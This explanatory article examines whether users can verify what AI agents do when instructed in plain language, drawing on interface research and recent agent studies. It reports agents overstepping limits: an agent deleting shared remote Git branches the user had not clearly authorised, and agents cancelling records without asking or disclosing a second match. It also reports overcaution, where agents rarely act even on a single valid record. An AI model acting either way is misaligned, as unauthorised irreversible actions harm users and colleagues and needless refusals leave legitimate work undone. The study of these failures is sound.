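# Plain-language control of AI agents: can users verify what an agent will do?

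## What changes when a sentence replaces a command?

Plain-language control of AI agents means describing a desired result in ordinary words and leaving a program to choose and carry out the steps. The program, called an agent, is a language model connected to tools. Each action it issues is a tool call, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a database write or a payment. People use agents to edit files, book flights, buy supplies and run servers. Many of these users could not have written the underlying commands themselves, and they may also be unable to tell whether the commands were the right ones.

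### The request to "clean up old branches"

Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents did something the user had not intended. Its March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several of these incidents in adapted form. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them, and issued a delete command.

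Programmers use the program Git to keep the history of their code. Git stores a project as a series of saved snapshots, called commits, and its official handbook defines a branch as a lightweight, movable pointer to one of these commits. In daily use, a branch is a named line of work. One programmer opens a branch to try out a new payment form, another opens one to fix a bug, and neither disturbs the other until somebody merges the finished work into the main version. Branch names pile up, and from time to time someone clears them out.

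Every programmer has a copy of the project on their own machine, with local branches, and a team usually shares another copy on a server, with remote branches. When a user deletes a local branch, the shared copy keeps the branch until the user separately asks to remove it there, as Loeliger explained in *Version Control with Git* (2009). Deleting a remote branch removes it from everyone else's view. According to Git-Mastery's lesson *Deleting Branches from a Remote*, this is a useful way to get rid of old or merged branches that nobody needs. The agent was doing a routine chore, but it did it on the server, where other people's work was.

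Anthropic nevertheless considers that the deletion went beyond what the user had allowed. The request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Under the company's rule for such cases, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Irreversible" may be slightly too strong, since a colleague with a local copy of a deleted branch can send it back to the server. But a user who typed four words doesn't know whether such a colleague exists. Anthropic does not report how many branches the agent deleted or whether anyone recovered them, so the incident shows how such deletions can happen but not how often they do.

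### Commands, objects and outcomes

Without an agent, the same user might have typed the commands. In Git, the command to delete a local branch is `git branch -d` followed by the branch's name. For a branch on a server named "origin", it is `git push origin --delete` followed by the name. Users are unlikely to guess these commands, so command languages of this kind shut out everyone who has not learned them. One advantage of such languages is that the user has to decide whether to delete the local or the remote branch before typing either command. The four-word English request does not require that decision, and it leaves other details unspecified too.

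In a direct manipulation interface, the user acts on visible objects instead of typing commands, and sees each effect at once. For example, the branches appear as rows in a window, and when the user selects a row and presses a button, the row disappears. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman coined the term, and *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) cites his conditions for it: the object of interest stays in view, physical actions or labelled buttons replace syntax, and operations are quick, incremental and reversible, with immediately visible effects.

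Hutchins and his co-authors, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, explained why such interfaces feel easy in terms of two distances. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system shows and what the user needs to know to judge it. A good interface shortens both, and the user has to think to bridge whatever distance remains.

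Their example of the gulf of evaluation is a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the water rises, but the only gauge shows the current level, so the operator has to watch it for a while, remember earlier readings and work out the rate. A display of the rate would remove that work. A list of the branches on a server after a clean-up has a similar problem. It shows only the branches that are there now, so a user who wants to know which ones are gone must remember what was there before.

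Hutchins and colleagues also contrasted two metaphors for an interface. In a "model world", the user acts on the objects, or on pictures that behave as the objects would. In a conversation, user and system exchange descriptions, through the interface, of a world that isn't shown. They credited the model world with the feeling of directness but did not think it suited every job. They wrote that repetitive operations go better in a script, and that direct manipulation has trouble distinguishing a single object from a class of objects, such as "old branches". On a server with three hundred branches, a user with a mouse might have to judge and select the old ones one by one, while those two words pick them all out. Hutchins and colleagues saw "great power" in descriptions, which users lose if they give up the conversation.

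With an agent, users again control the computer by conversing with an intermediary, now one far more capable than any that existed in 1985. This also brings back an earlier attitude toward the computer. Looking back on the Xerox Star, an early office computer with icons and a mouse, Johnson and Roberts remarked in *Direct manipulation* that such interfaces encourage people to think of the computer as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant, an agent or a coworker.

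The current name for the arrangement, "intent-based outcome specification", comes from the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen. *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (Nielsen, 2023) divides the history of computing by who decides what, and when. From about 1945, users handed in a complete batch of instructions, often on punched cards, and collected a printout the next morning. From about 1964, user and computer took turns, one command at a time. Nielsen groups typed commands and clicks on icons together here because the user chooses every step with both. With generative AI, the user states the result and leaves the steps to the system, and any interface that works this way is intent-based. In his example of a car door, turning a key is a command, and telling the car that one wants it unlocked is an intent.

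Nielsen already saw that users who do not know how a system produced a result can find it harder to correct. His main example, though, was a magazine illustration, which anybody can judge by looking at it. In March 2026, he returned to the subject in *Intent by Discovery*, this time writing about systems that book tickets, send emails and alter shared documents, and he set a higher standard for requests. He argued that a usable intent contains the desired outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour and a boundary around what the system may do. "Plan my Chicago trip" falls short unless the system also knows the budget, which meetings cannot move, and whether it may buy tickets or only prepare options. By that standard, "clean up old branches" gives only a vague outcome, with no constraints or boundary.

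### From one sentence to many tool calls

A language model without tools can only return text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Tools let it read files, run commands and reach outside services. The software around the model connects the two in a loop, which Anthropic sets out for developers roughly as follows:

1. The model receives the user's sentence, along with standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the conversation so far.
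2. The model produces an answer in words, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a short structured request that gives the name of a tool and the details it needs, for instance the exact command to run.
3. The surrounding software runs the call and collects whatever comes back, such as a list of files or an error message.
4. That result becomes part of the model's input, and the model produces its next output in the light of it.
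5. When an output contains no tool call, the loop ends and the user receives the final text.

Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". Tests are small programs that check whether code behaves properly. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again, and this time they pass. It then reports in one sentence that the bug is fixed and the tests succeed. The agent makes five tool calls between the user's request and its report, and a larger job can take dozens.

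There may be no complete list of steps for a user to check when the work begins, because each call in the loop depends on what the previous one returned. In the branch incident, the agent could match names only after it had seen the listing. The model's output also determines when the task counts as complete, because the loop stops when the model produces no further call. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a short job as ending with the agent handing back something "it believes works", which the user then tries out. Some calls also leave no saved state to restore. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it so that the user can rewind, but Anthropic warns that these copies cannot undo actions on remote systems such as databases. They therefore cannot reverse a deletion on a Git server.

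### Anticipating an action and checking it

Discussions of control often conflate anticipating, which is knowing beforehand what will happen, with checking, which is judging an action that the agent has proposed or finished. The two rarely separate in direct manipulation, since a user who selects a row and presses Delete expects that row to disappear and sees it disappear. With an agent, a user can easily do one without the other. The user in Anthropic's incident may not have expected the agent to act on the server, but could still have recognised the mistake immediately on seeing a colleague's branch in a list of proposed deletions. Another user may correctly foresee that the agent will delete remote branches but be unable to tell whether its pattern matches the right ones.

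Verification means establishing, from evidence the user can examine, that an action matches what the user wanted. A hunch that the agent usually gets things right is not verification, even if the hunch is correct. A successful run is not enough either, because a command that deletes the wrong branch can also run successfully.

Before agents were in wide use, *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) sorted the questions a user has by time. Before the work starts, the user needs to know what the agent can do and what it is about to do; while it runs, what it is doing; and afterwards, whether it reached the goal and what else it changed. Among the problems the paper found at every stage, the first was how to help the user verify the agent's behaviour. The scheme is based on the authors' experience of building agents and on earlier literature, and most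 of its examples are imagined. In one, an agent that manages storage deletes files it takes to be obsolete, including critical project documents. About sixteen months later, Anthropic published a similar but real incident, the branch deletion.

Timing alone does not tell a user what to look at. There are four things to inspect, and each asks for a different kind of knowledge:

- **The system's understanding** is what it takes the request to mean, for instance "remove from the shared server every branch that nobody has changed for three months". A user who had their own laptop in mind could object to that sentence without knowing a single Git command.
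- **The plan** is the intended series of steps: list the branches, match the old ones, delete the matches. All of it can be sensible while the pattern in the middle is wrong.
- **Each action** is the exact tool call, which a permission prompt may put before the user for approval. This is the most precise evidence of the four, but it comes in the command language that many users went to the agent to avoid.
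- **The result** is the state of the files, accounts or servers afterwards, including changes nobody asked for. It is evidence of what actually happened, and for an irreversible action it comes too late to prevent anything.

Nielsen argues in his 2026 article that the interface should show what the system has inferred about the user's intent, what it is doing and what it plans to do next. He also wants the interface to issue a receipt afterward that lists what the system changed, which assumptions it used and what the user can still undo.

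The claim to test is that plain language narrows the gulf of execution and can widen the gulf of evaluation. The first half seems true for requests like the one about branches, where four English words replaced commands that take some learning. Nielsen supports the second half by arguing that users of graphical interfaces often knew what had happened because they had carried out each step themselves, and that they lose this knowledge when an agent does the work. Execution then takes little effort, he says, and "evaluation becomes the bottleneck". This is his judgement after four decades in the field, and he gives no measurements of people supervising agents.

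The "can" in the claim matters because older interfaces were not all easy to evaluate. Nielsen himself recalls that Unix, an operating system controlled by typed commands, gave no feedback unless a command failed. An agent can describe its work in the same ordinary language as the request, and a user baffled by a list of branch names can ask what they refer to. If people who know nothing of Git could reliably use such descriptions to stop a wrong deletion, the second half of the claim would not hold for them. However, the description may come from the same model that misread the request.

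## What does plain language make easier, and what does the user give up?

The main advantage of plain language is that users already know it. *Natural Language as an Interface Style* (Long, 1994), a review of earlier research, lists what designers hoped to gain: nothing new to learn, little to forget between sessions, and one language for many programs. Even crude systems delivered some of these benefits. Long describes a 1989 experiment by Napier and colleagues in which people worked on a spreadsheet either through menus or by typing a restricted form of English. Significantly more people in the English group solved the problems, and their lead grew with practice. English-like commands may be easier to remember, and Napier and colleagues also suggested that the program's use of context let people give one broad instruction where the menus required a series of detailed ones. In *A Comparison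 of Linear Keyword and Restricted Natural Language Data Base Interfaces*, a laboratory experiment on data retrieval, novices also did significantly better with restricted English than with a keyword language.

Companies now sell agents to the public on this basis. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) collected 102 products marketed as AI agents and sorted them by their advertised uses. They excluded specialist tools such as Cursor, a code editor for programmers, but included Lovable, which lets people who can't program build websites and apps. Makers advertised 98 of the products for finding information, 36 for automating work in other software and 31 for analysing data. These counts show what companies promise people without training, but not how many such people use the products or how well they use them.

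### What a command teaches

Someone who learns a command language learns more than its spelling. An example comes from Jarke, Turner and colleagues (1983), in *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval*, who worked with the alumni records of New York University's business school. A member of staff wants the names of all alumni in California whose surnames begin with S. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the request looks like this:

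```
select lastname, firstname
from donors
where srccode = 'al' and state = 'ca' and lastname like 's%';
```

To write it, a person has to know that the "donors" table includes people who are not alumni, and that a code marks the alumni. The person also has to know what each condition does. Without the condition on the code, the list would include Californians who gave money but are not alumni.

Someone who knows enough to write this query can also read another person's version, or an agent's, and notice that the code is missing. A user who asks in English never needs to learn about the code, and so has no reason to look for it. The people who gain the most from plain language are therefore also the least able to check the result. A database administrator who switches to English saves some typing and can still read the query, while an office worker gets a list that was out of reach before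 but cannot tell from the query whether it is the right one.

Users who skip the command language give up the ability to read the agent's action, but they may still be able to judge the result, depending on what else they know. The office worker may know the donors personally and spot a name that does not belong without knowing any SQL. To test the argument directly, researchers could plant errors in an agent's work and count the errors that novices and experts each catch.

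Users can also learn commands while they use a system. Long describes a 1986 experiment by Slator and colleagues in which people created graphs by typing requests in English, which a hidden operator carried out. Some of them saw the equivalent command for each request. They quickly started using the command syntax and made significantly fewer ambiguous requests than people who had not seen the commands. An agent that displays its commands could therefore teach users some of what they skipped by using plain language. However, Long does not report whether the people who saw the commands became good at recognising a wrong one.

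### English against SQL

Researchers began comparing English with formal query languages long before language models. In a laboratory experiment in the early 1980s, twenty people solved one set of data-retrieval problems in English and another in SEQUEL, an early form of SQL. Their accuracy did not differ. They worked faster in SEQUEL, but only if they had done the English session first. The advantage appeared mainly in problems about how to structure the search, which SEQUEL's syntax lays out for the user. In another small experiment, people asked roughly as many valid questions in English as in a formal language, but those using English asked significantly more questions that the database could not answer. That fits the idea that a formal language shows its users what the system contains.

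Jarke and colleagues wanted to test the system on real work. They had planned for deans and fund-raising staff to use it themselves, but these people had neither the time nor the patience for a research project. The researchers instead paid eight people aged 22 to 30, all with a little computing experience, to answer requests from the staff. Half started with SQL and half with a prototype that accepted a restricted English, built on a grammar of some 800 rules. After about six weeks they swapped. Everyone received training in the database and in each language before using it, so the English users had lessons too, mostly about which sentences the program would reject. The participants worked on 87 tasks and submitted 1,081 queries.

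| | SQL | Restricted English |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an essentially correct solution | 44.2% | 17.1% |
| The same, counting only fully solvable tasks | 52.4% | 23.6% |
| Average length of a query, in words and symbols | 34.2 | 10.6 |
| Average number of queries per task | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Average time per task | 108 minutes | 120 minutes |

English queries were a third as long as SQL queries, but people needed more of them and took slightly longer overall. On the 28 requests people attempted in both languages, SQL did better on 17, English did better on five, and the two tied on six.

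There are several reasons to be cautious about the gap. Bugs in the English program persisted through most of the first phase, when only 4.8% of English tasks succeeded. In the second phase, 30.0% succeeded, against 50.0% for SQL. One person accounted for more than half of all the successes in English. All the participants worked over noisy telephone lines. *Natural language for database queries* (1983), on a laboratory experiment from the same project, was more encouraging and reported "some promise" for English under certain conditions.

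The patterns of failure are more useful today than the success rates. SQL users failed mostly through their own mistakes, such as typing errors and faulty syntax. English users failed most often because the program lacked a function they needed, and in about half of their sessions they reported that they could not figure out how to do the task. Current language models accept almost any wording, so much of this trouble has gone away. But the people in the study at least knew they were stuck. Users of an agent that accepts every sentence don't get the warning that a rejected sentence provides.

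One result counts against a strong link between learning and checking. Jarke and colleagues asked participants how each session had gone and compared the answers with their own grading. The researchers graded 26.6% of the English sessions as at least partly successful, while participants reported success in 17.3%. For SQL, the figures were 45.1% and 39.1%. In both languages, participants were if anything too pessimistic about their work. Similar totals don't prove that they judged each session correctly. Unlike the untrained users that agents now attract, they also knew the database, had a dictionary of its codes and, by the second phase, had learned SQL.

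### Dijkstra's case for formal notation

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra rejected the idea of instructing computers in ordinary language. He was answering people who blamed formal notation for the difficulty of programming. They argued that if machines understood Dutch or English, they would take on more of the human's burden.

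Dijkstra replies that two parties who share a job also have to communicate, which is also work, so a change of interface can leave both of them with more to do. He says Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and progress came only when Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole designed symbols for it. Symbols help because anyone who manipulates them only has to follow a few simple rules, and those rules exclude many kinds of nonsense that are almost impossible to avoid in ordinary prose. Schoolchildren can therefore do what once took a genius. He argues that what people call the naturalness of their native tongue is the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

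He also predicted, on what he called a gut feeling, that machines people could program in their native tongues would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". He guessed that if computing had started with ordinary language alone, it might have taken a few thousand years to arrive at a usable formal system. People now give agents instructions in English every day, less than fifty years after he published this, so he was wrong if he meant that nobody would build such machines. He underestimated how well a machine could learn to translate English into formal commands. Formal notation remains, because a tool call still contains an exact command, but the machine now writes it instead of the user.

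Dijkstra has a better case that plain language is difficult to use, since "clean up old branches" sounds complete although it doesn't specify which branches to delete. But formal notation protects its users less than his essay suggests, because a command that deletes the wrong branch can still be well formed. Dijkstra concedes this when he describes the machine behind a programming language as an automaton that will carry out nonsensical instructions, and Jarke's participants solved fewer than half of their tasks in SQL. Formal rules catch instructions that make no sense, but not sensible instructions that the user did not intend. They also help only people who have learned them. Someone who would never have learned to code a website may have no website without plain language, and Dijkstra does not consider this.

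In a short note from the 1960s, Dijkstra raised an objection that applies more closely to agents. He was writing about programming languages made to look like something more familiar, and he imagined a person who understands the problem but knows nothing about programming, and who has to correct the program. He conjectured, without an experiment, that familiar words would mislead this person, who would probably be "satisfied if he recognizes the problem". Recognising that a text is about deleting old branches is much easier than establishing that following it would delete the right ones.

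### Shneiderman, Maes and Norman on delegation

By 1997 the question had shifted from how people should phrase instructions to whether they should delegate tasks at all. The researchers Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated this at two conferences that year, and the magazine *interactions* printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation. Maes ran a group at the MIT Media Laboratory that built software agents, by which she meant programs that know a user's preferences and act for the user without waiting for each command.

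Shneiderman wanted interfaces that users can understand and predict, because only then will users accept responsibility for what they do. He showed a chart that plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days until a decision on their treatment. Some odd lines looked like a software bug but turned out to be groups of young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing drugs. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person can spot in a tenth of a second.

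Maes replied that the conditions such interfaces were designed for were disappearing. Twenty years earlier, a computer had one user, and every file was where that user had put it. Now computers were connected to a network that changed constantly, and most users had no training. They also had more to keep track of than they could manage, so she argued that they would eventually have to delegate. Her laboratory had built agents that sold second-hand goods. A student could tell one to sell a CD within two months, ask $12 at first, accept no less than $9, and lower the price only near the end.

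She conceded that a person who never repairs a car will not learn about cars, but said this is no problem as long as somebody is always available to repair it. Even with a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would not want to fix it herself. She didn't mind giving up control over the details if the job came out more or less right.

The comparison with a mechanic is a good one. A driver can tell whether the car starts but not whether the brakes will last, and for that relies on the mechanic's training and the garage's responsibility for its work. People reasonably delegate things they cannot check, but they usually have something else to rely on. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes answered that she worked on problems where an error does little harm, such as a web page that turns out not to interest the user, because it would be very hard to build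 agents that are always right. Her defence does not cover today's agents, which delete files and make payments.

During the second debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Another researcher, Alan Wexelblat, was using the camera to photograph the event. He did not know that it focused on whatever lay in a small area at the centre of the frame, so most of his pictures show a sharp poster behind blurred speakers. Shneiderman discovered this only when he went through the slides afterwards. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for providing no feedback.

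Shneiderman and Maes ended up agreeing more than the title of their debate suggests. Shneiderman accepted automation below the surface, as in a car engine that adjusts its own fuel mixture, provided the driver can still predict what the car will do. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it.

Donald Norman, who had helped define the gulfs of execution and evaluation, thought the main difficulties with agents would be social (*How Might People Interact with Agents*, 1997). He thought people would accept agents if they felt in control, if safeguards stopped runaway programs, if their private matters stayed private, and if they had an accurate idea of what agents can do. In his view, an agent should ask permission before doing anything expensive, and the user should always be able to trace what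 it did and undo it. The design should hide complexity while still revealing the operations underneath. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to do all this.

Users can feel in control of an agent without being in control of it, and Norman treated the two separately. He asked for both a technical guarantee that everything is in order and reassurance to the user that it is. Reassurance alone would make people comfortable but no safer. He also expected users to want full reports at first and to find them annoying once they trusted the agent, though they would still want to be able to ask for them, as people like to be able to look through their bank records. He said less about the problem that a record of actions is of little use to someone who cannot read it.

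### Thirty-one people using Operator and Manus

Shome and colleagues watched 31 people try two agents that were on sale in 2025, Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which OpenAI has since folded into ChatGPT Agent. Both could search the web and operate a computer on the user's behalf. None of the participants had used an agent before, but 20 used generative AI tools daily or almost daily. Each participant thought aloud while spending up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, chosen from three: planning a three-day holiday, preparing slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The researchers chose familiar tasks so that any trouble would come from the agents, not the subject.

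Participants generally managed the tasks and liked the agents. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored out of 100, average scores ranged from 69.2 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making slides with Manus. Even participants who could not finish a task judged the agents generously.

The users often overestimated or underestimated what the agents could do. Some thought they had to give the agent a task one step at a time, then found that it treated the first step as the entire job. One expected to supply source material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. Others assumed Operator had a slide-making program built in. When it asked them to press "Take Over" and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves, and one complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". Another wondered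 whether turning off the display of the agent's reasoning would make it work faster.

Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error. Operator usually froze without any message, and many users did not realise that anything had gone wrong. They blamed the website, their computer's security settings or their own ignorance, and kept rewording the request until the interviewer stepped in. The error count reflects that year's products, and newer agents may freeze less often.

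Better products are less likely to remove the trouble participants had in understanding what the agents were doing. Manus displayed a running log of its actions. One participant saw entries such as "scrolling down" and "clicking element" and could not tell whether they were jargon or signs of a fault. Another watched an agent write HTML and JavaScript, the languages of web pages, and concluded that the slides would probably not turn out as hoped. Web code is an ordinary way to make slides, so the code itself was no reason for doubt. A more technically knowledgeable participant asked why the agent was clicking through a browser when it could have requested the data directly from the websites' programming interfaces. This is only one person, and Shome and colleagues did not set out to compare novices with experts, but the difference is what one would expect from the link between learning and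 checking.

The same people were much better at judging results. They complained that slides had too much text and poor images, and almost no one who had used Manus was ready to present the deck as it was. One noticed that Manus had recommended courses that did not exist. Another doubted a rental car at $10 a day. They knew from experience what a presentable slide looks like and what a car costs. A person without technical training can read an itinerary, a slide deck or a budget, but the study included no task like deleting remote branches, where the result is a list of names that means little to an outsider.

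## Why does one request leave so many actions open?

A request is underspecified when several different actions would satisfy its words. Most everyday requests are underspecified, but people seldom notice because a human listener fills the gaps from shared knowledge. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an instruction to a programming agent underspecified if it leaves open which operation to perform, which object to perform it on, or how far the operation may reach. They tested agents on 69 routine jobs, such as deleting stale branches, using 32 versions of the instruction for each job and keeping everything else the same. Agents changed the wrong thing mainly because the instruction was vague about the object, as in "the old one".

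### Twenty-four readings of "clean up old branches"

The user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" left at least four questions open:

| Question | Possible answers | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which copy of the project? | Local or remote | Reference: which objects the words pick out |
| How old is "old"? | Untouched for a month, three months or a year | Scope: how many objects to include |
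| May unfinished work go too? | Merged branches only, or unmerged ones as well | An unstated limit |
| What does "clean up" mean? | Delete or archive | A default: what to do when nobody has specified it |

The answers combine into 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 24 readings. The three age limits are only examples, and a fourth would bring the total to 32. In the mildest reading, the agent works on the user's laptop and archives merged branches that nobody has touched for a year. In the harshest, it works on the shared server and deletes every branch that has been idle for a month, including unmerged work. In six of the 24 readings, the agent deletes branches from the server, and in three of those it also deletes unmerged work.

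These readings are not equally likely, and some may lead to the same action. If every branch on the server is either a week old or two years old, all three age limits select the same branches. Somebody therefore has to look at the branches to find out how much the ambiguity matters. A longer request, such as "delete the merged branches on my laptop that nobody has touched for three months", would settle all four questions, but the user has to know that these distinctions exist to write it.

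Even in shorter requests, it can be unclear what a phrase refers to. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Verbs can be ambiguous too. The failures examined in *AgentAbstain* (2026) include five instructions whose verbs have several practical meanings, such as "finalize", which could mean save or send. None of the models pointed out the ambiguity to the user. These are selected cases, so they do not show how common the problem is.

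*LHAW* (2026) instead sorts the omissions into missing goals, constraints, inputs and context, based on agents' failures in 33 tasks. When the expected output was unclear, agents produced work that was correct under some interpretation of the request but did not fully meet the user's needs.

Users are especially unlikely to notice that they left out a limit, because the agent usually still finishes the job and gives no warning. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared complete instructions with versions in which one kind of information was ambiguous or missing. Without a clear goal, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. Without clear context, agents processed more text but did not succeed more often. Without clear constraints, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. This last figure is partly a result of the test's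 design, because agents were scored on constraints they had not clearly received.

### Choosing the level of detail

Adding detail to a request helps only up to a point, because a user who lists every branch to delete has removed the ambiguity but has also done most of the work. People normally compress their requests. In *From Abstraction to Action*, Lisha and Tsarfaty (2026) give the example "add a 'total' row to each table in the report", which stands for many separate edits. They tested models on instructions from a drawing game, where "a blue flower" means seven coloured tiles in a particular arrangement. Giving the models a vocabulary of 41 operations, which the researchers had written for the game, helped more as the instructions became more abstract and made little difference on the most concrete ones. Models that had to devise their own vocabulary gained only part of this benefit.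 Some ambiguity therefore comes from the lack of a shared vocabulary for the task, and a longer request may not remove it.

Researchers call the user's side of this problem abstraction matching. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), a study of people analysing spreadsheets, defines it as choosing, from a nearly unlimited range of wordings, one that the system will reliably turn into the right action. The wording has to match the system's available actions in granularity and detail. In the paper's example, a cook wants to avoid overcooking an egg, and a voice assistant can set a two-minute timer. The cook has to realise that a timer would solve the problem and then ask for one in words that work.

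Language models accept far more wordings than earlier systems, but Liu and colleagues point out that this makes it harder for users to learn which ones work. The model may interpret a request in a way the user cannot see or generalise from, so a user whose request about branches happens to work has learned little about how the model will handle the next one.

*Making Abstraction Concrete* (Min, Hollan and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 457 papers about interactive systems to propose adding a third gulf, the gulf of abstraction, to those of execution and evaluation. This gulf is the mismatch between how a user thinks about information and how the system represents it. A system overshoots when it works at a higher level than the user needs, as when a summary leaves out the detail the user was looking for. It undershoots when it works at too low a level, as when an experienced Photoshop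 user has to build the same kind of object repeatedly from single brush strokes.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that this gulf corresponds to what the 1985 paper called semantic distance, so their proposal is partly a new name for an existing idea. They add that a language model has no fixed level of abstraction for users to learn, so the user is trying to match "a moving target". In the text editor vi, by contrast, someone who learns that typing "dw" deletes a word can rely on it from then on. The proposal is a way of describing interfaces, and they have not tested whether it predicts users' mistakes.

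### What a request takes for granted

"Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" is precise if the airline has only one reservation under that name. If there are two, the request is ambiguous, and the user may not know it. The request assumes that there is only one reservation, and linguists call this kind of background assumption a presupposition. The philosopher David Lewis observed that listeners usually supply a missing presupposition themselves "provided that nobody objects". *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents, for which a tool's result can serve as the objection. For example, a search that returns two reservations contradicts the assumption that there is only one.

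They set a formal standard for when an agent may act. Let Π(u) be the set of claims behind an instruction u, and let σ be the agent's evidence, meaning all the states of the world that could have produced what it has observed. Each claim φ is likewise the set of states in which it is true. An action is licensed only if every claim in Π(u) meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

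- **Settled** (σ ⊆ φ): the evidence shows that the claim is true. For example, a search that lists every match returns one reservation.
- **Resolved** (φ ∈ Q ∩ V): the agent has put the claim to the user as an open question (Q), and the user has decided it in favour of the action or explicitly authorised the action as it stands (V).
- **Disclosed** (φ ∈ D): the agent has told the user about the claim while the action can still be undone. It might cancel one reservation and then mention the other while the user can still reverse the cancellation.

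This rule is strict because it requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a second match is. Other researchers weigh the value of a question against the trouble of answering it, which may suit small errands better. The strict rule is easier to defend when an action is irreversible and affects someone else's record.

The standard also implies a limit that no agent can overcome by reasoning. Suppose a search returns only the first match, and every other permitted lookup also gives the same results whether one record fits or two. An agent chooses each step from what it has seen so far, so at every step until it asks a question, it is equally likely to make a cancellation in both situations. If α₁ and α₂ are the probabilities that it acts before asking when one and two records match, respectively, then α₁ = α₂. If the lookups differ slightly, so that the distributions of what the agent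 sees are at most ε apart, the two probabilities also differ by at most ε.

Neither a warning in the agent's instructions nor a second program that reviews the same evidence gets around this limit. Zhao and colleagues prove that any such check reduces how often the agent acts by the same amount in both situations, so it can prevent wrong cancellations only by holding up equally many correct ones. To treat the two situations differently, the agent needs an answer from the user or a lookup that distinguishes them.

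### When the search hides a second record

To test what agents do, Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 task templates in 14 subject areas. Each agent could search a small set of records, open one by its number and perform one irreversible action. Its standing instructions described only its role, such as travel assistant. The researchers varied what the search returned and ran each combination 80 times per agent. They tested 36 earlier agents this way, and separately ran Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026, on selected combinations. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agents acted without asking.

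| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| First of two matches, no sign of the other | 79 | 100 | 93 | 96 |
| The same, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| First of two matches, with a count of two | 54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both matches | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing that a second reservation existed was much less effective than seeing it at stopping the earlier agents from acting. Most of them could report the number of reservations correctly when asked, and many mentioned it in their reasoning before cancelling the one in view. Agents given only the count could find the second record with one search. The earlier agents acted in 8.4% of the runs in which they had opened that record and in 73.9% of those in which they had not. Agents chose whether to look, so part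 of this difference may reflect a general tendency to be careful. But when the researchers increased only the reasoning effort of one agent, gpt-oss-120b, it went from opening the second record in 8% of runs to 95%, and from acting in 95% to 3%.

When a count revealed the second record, the newest models opened it every time and then never acted. A better model can avoid this failure by retrieving the available evidence. When the search gave no sign of a second record, the models had no such evidence to retrieve, and the newest ones acted in over 90% of runs, as one would expect from the bound. This condition is also somewhat unfair to them, because the search tool's description gave no hint that it might leave records out.

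A note that other records might match made the newest models cautious even when only one record matched. They acted in at most 14% of runs with two matching records and at most 13% with one, so most users with a single reservation would have to answer an unnecessary question. A standing instruction to ask when in doubt had a similar side effect on the earlier agents. It reduced how often they acted from 54% to 9% when the search counted a second match, but 16 of the 36 agents then rarely acted even on a single listed record.

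A false claim in a request can make an agent less likely to act, or more likely. In another set of tasks, users gave a reason for the action that the records could contradict, such as "Delete the branch 'retry-handling'. It has no open pull requests." (A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch.) When the claim was false and the search gave the number of pull requests or other dependent items, 27 of the earlier agents acted in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. They seem to have checked the claim against the record. But among 18 agents that reliably acted on a single record, adding "There is only one" to the flight request raised the rate of acting from 65% to 78%, even though the search counted two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check claims about the record they are looking at but trust claims about other records. The newest models did not act on either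 kind of false claim.

Making the action reversible did not lead to much disclosure. In the one test of this, 13 of the earlier agents had a tool that could restore what they had cancelled or deleted. Agents that had previously held back acted more often, but of the 12 that acted after seeing a count, 11 told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs. Users who don't know that an action may need reversing are unlikely to ask for it.

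### Two customers with the same name

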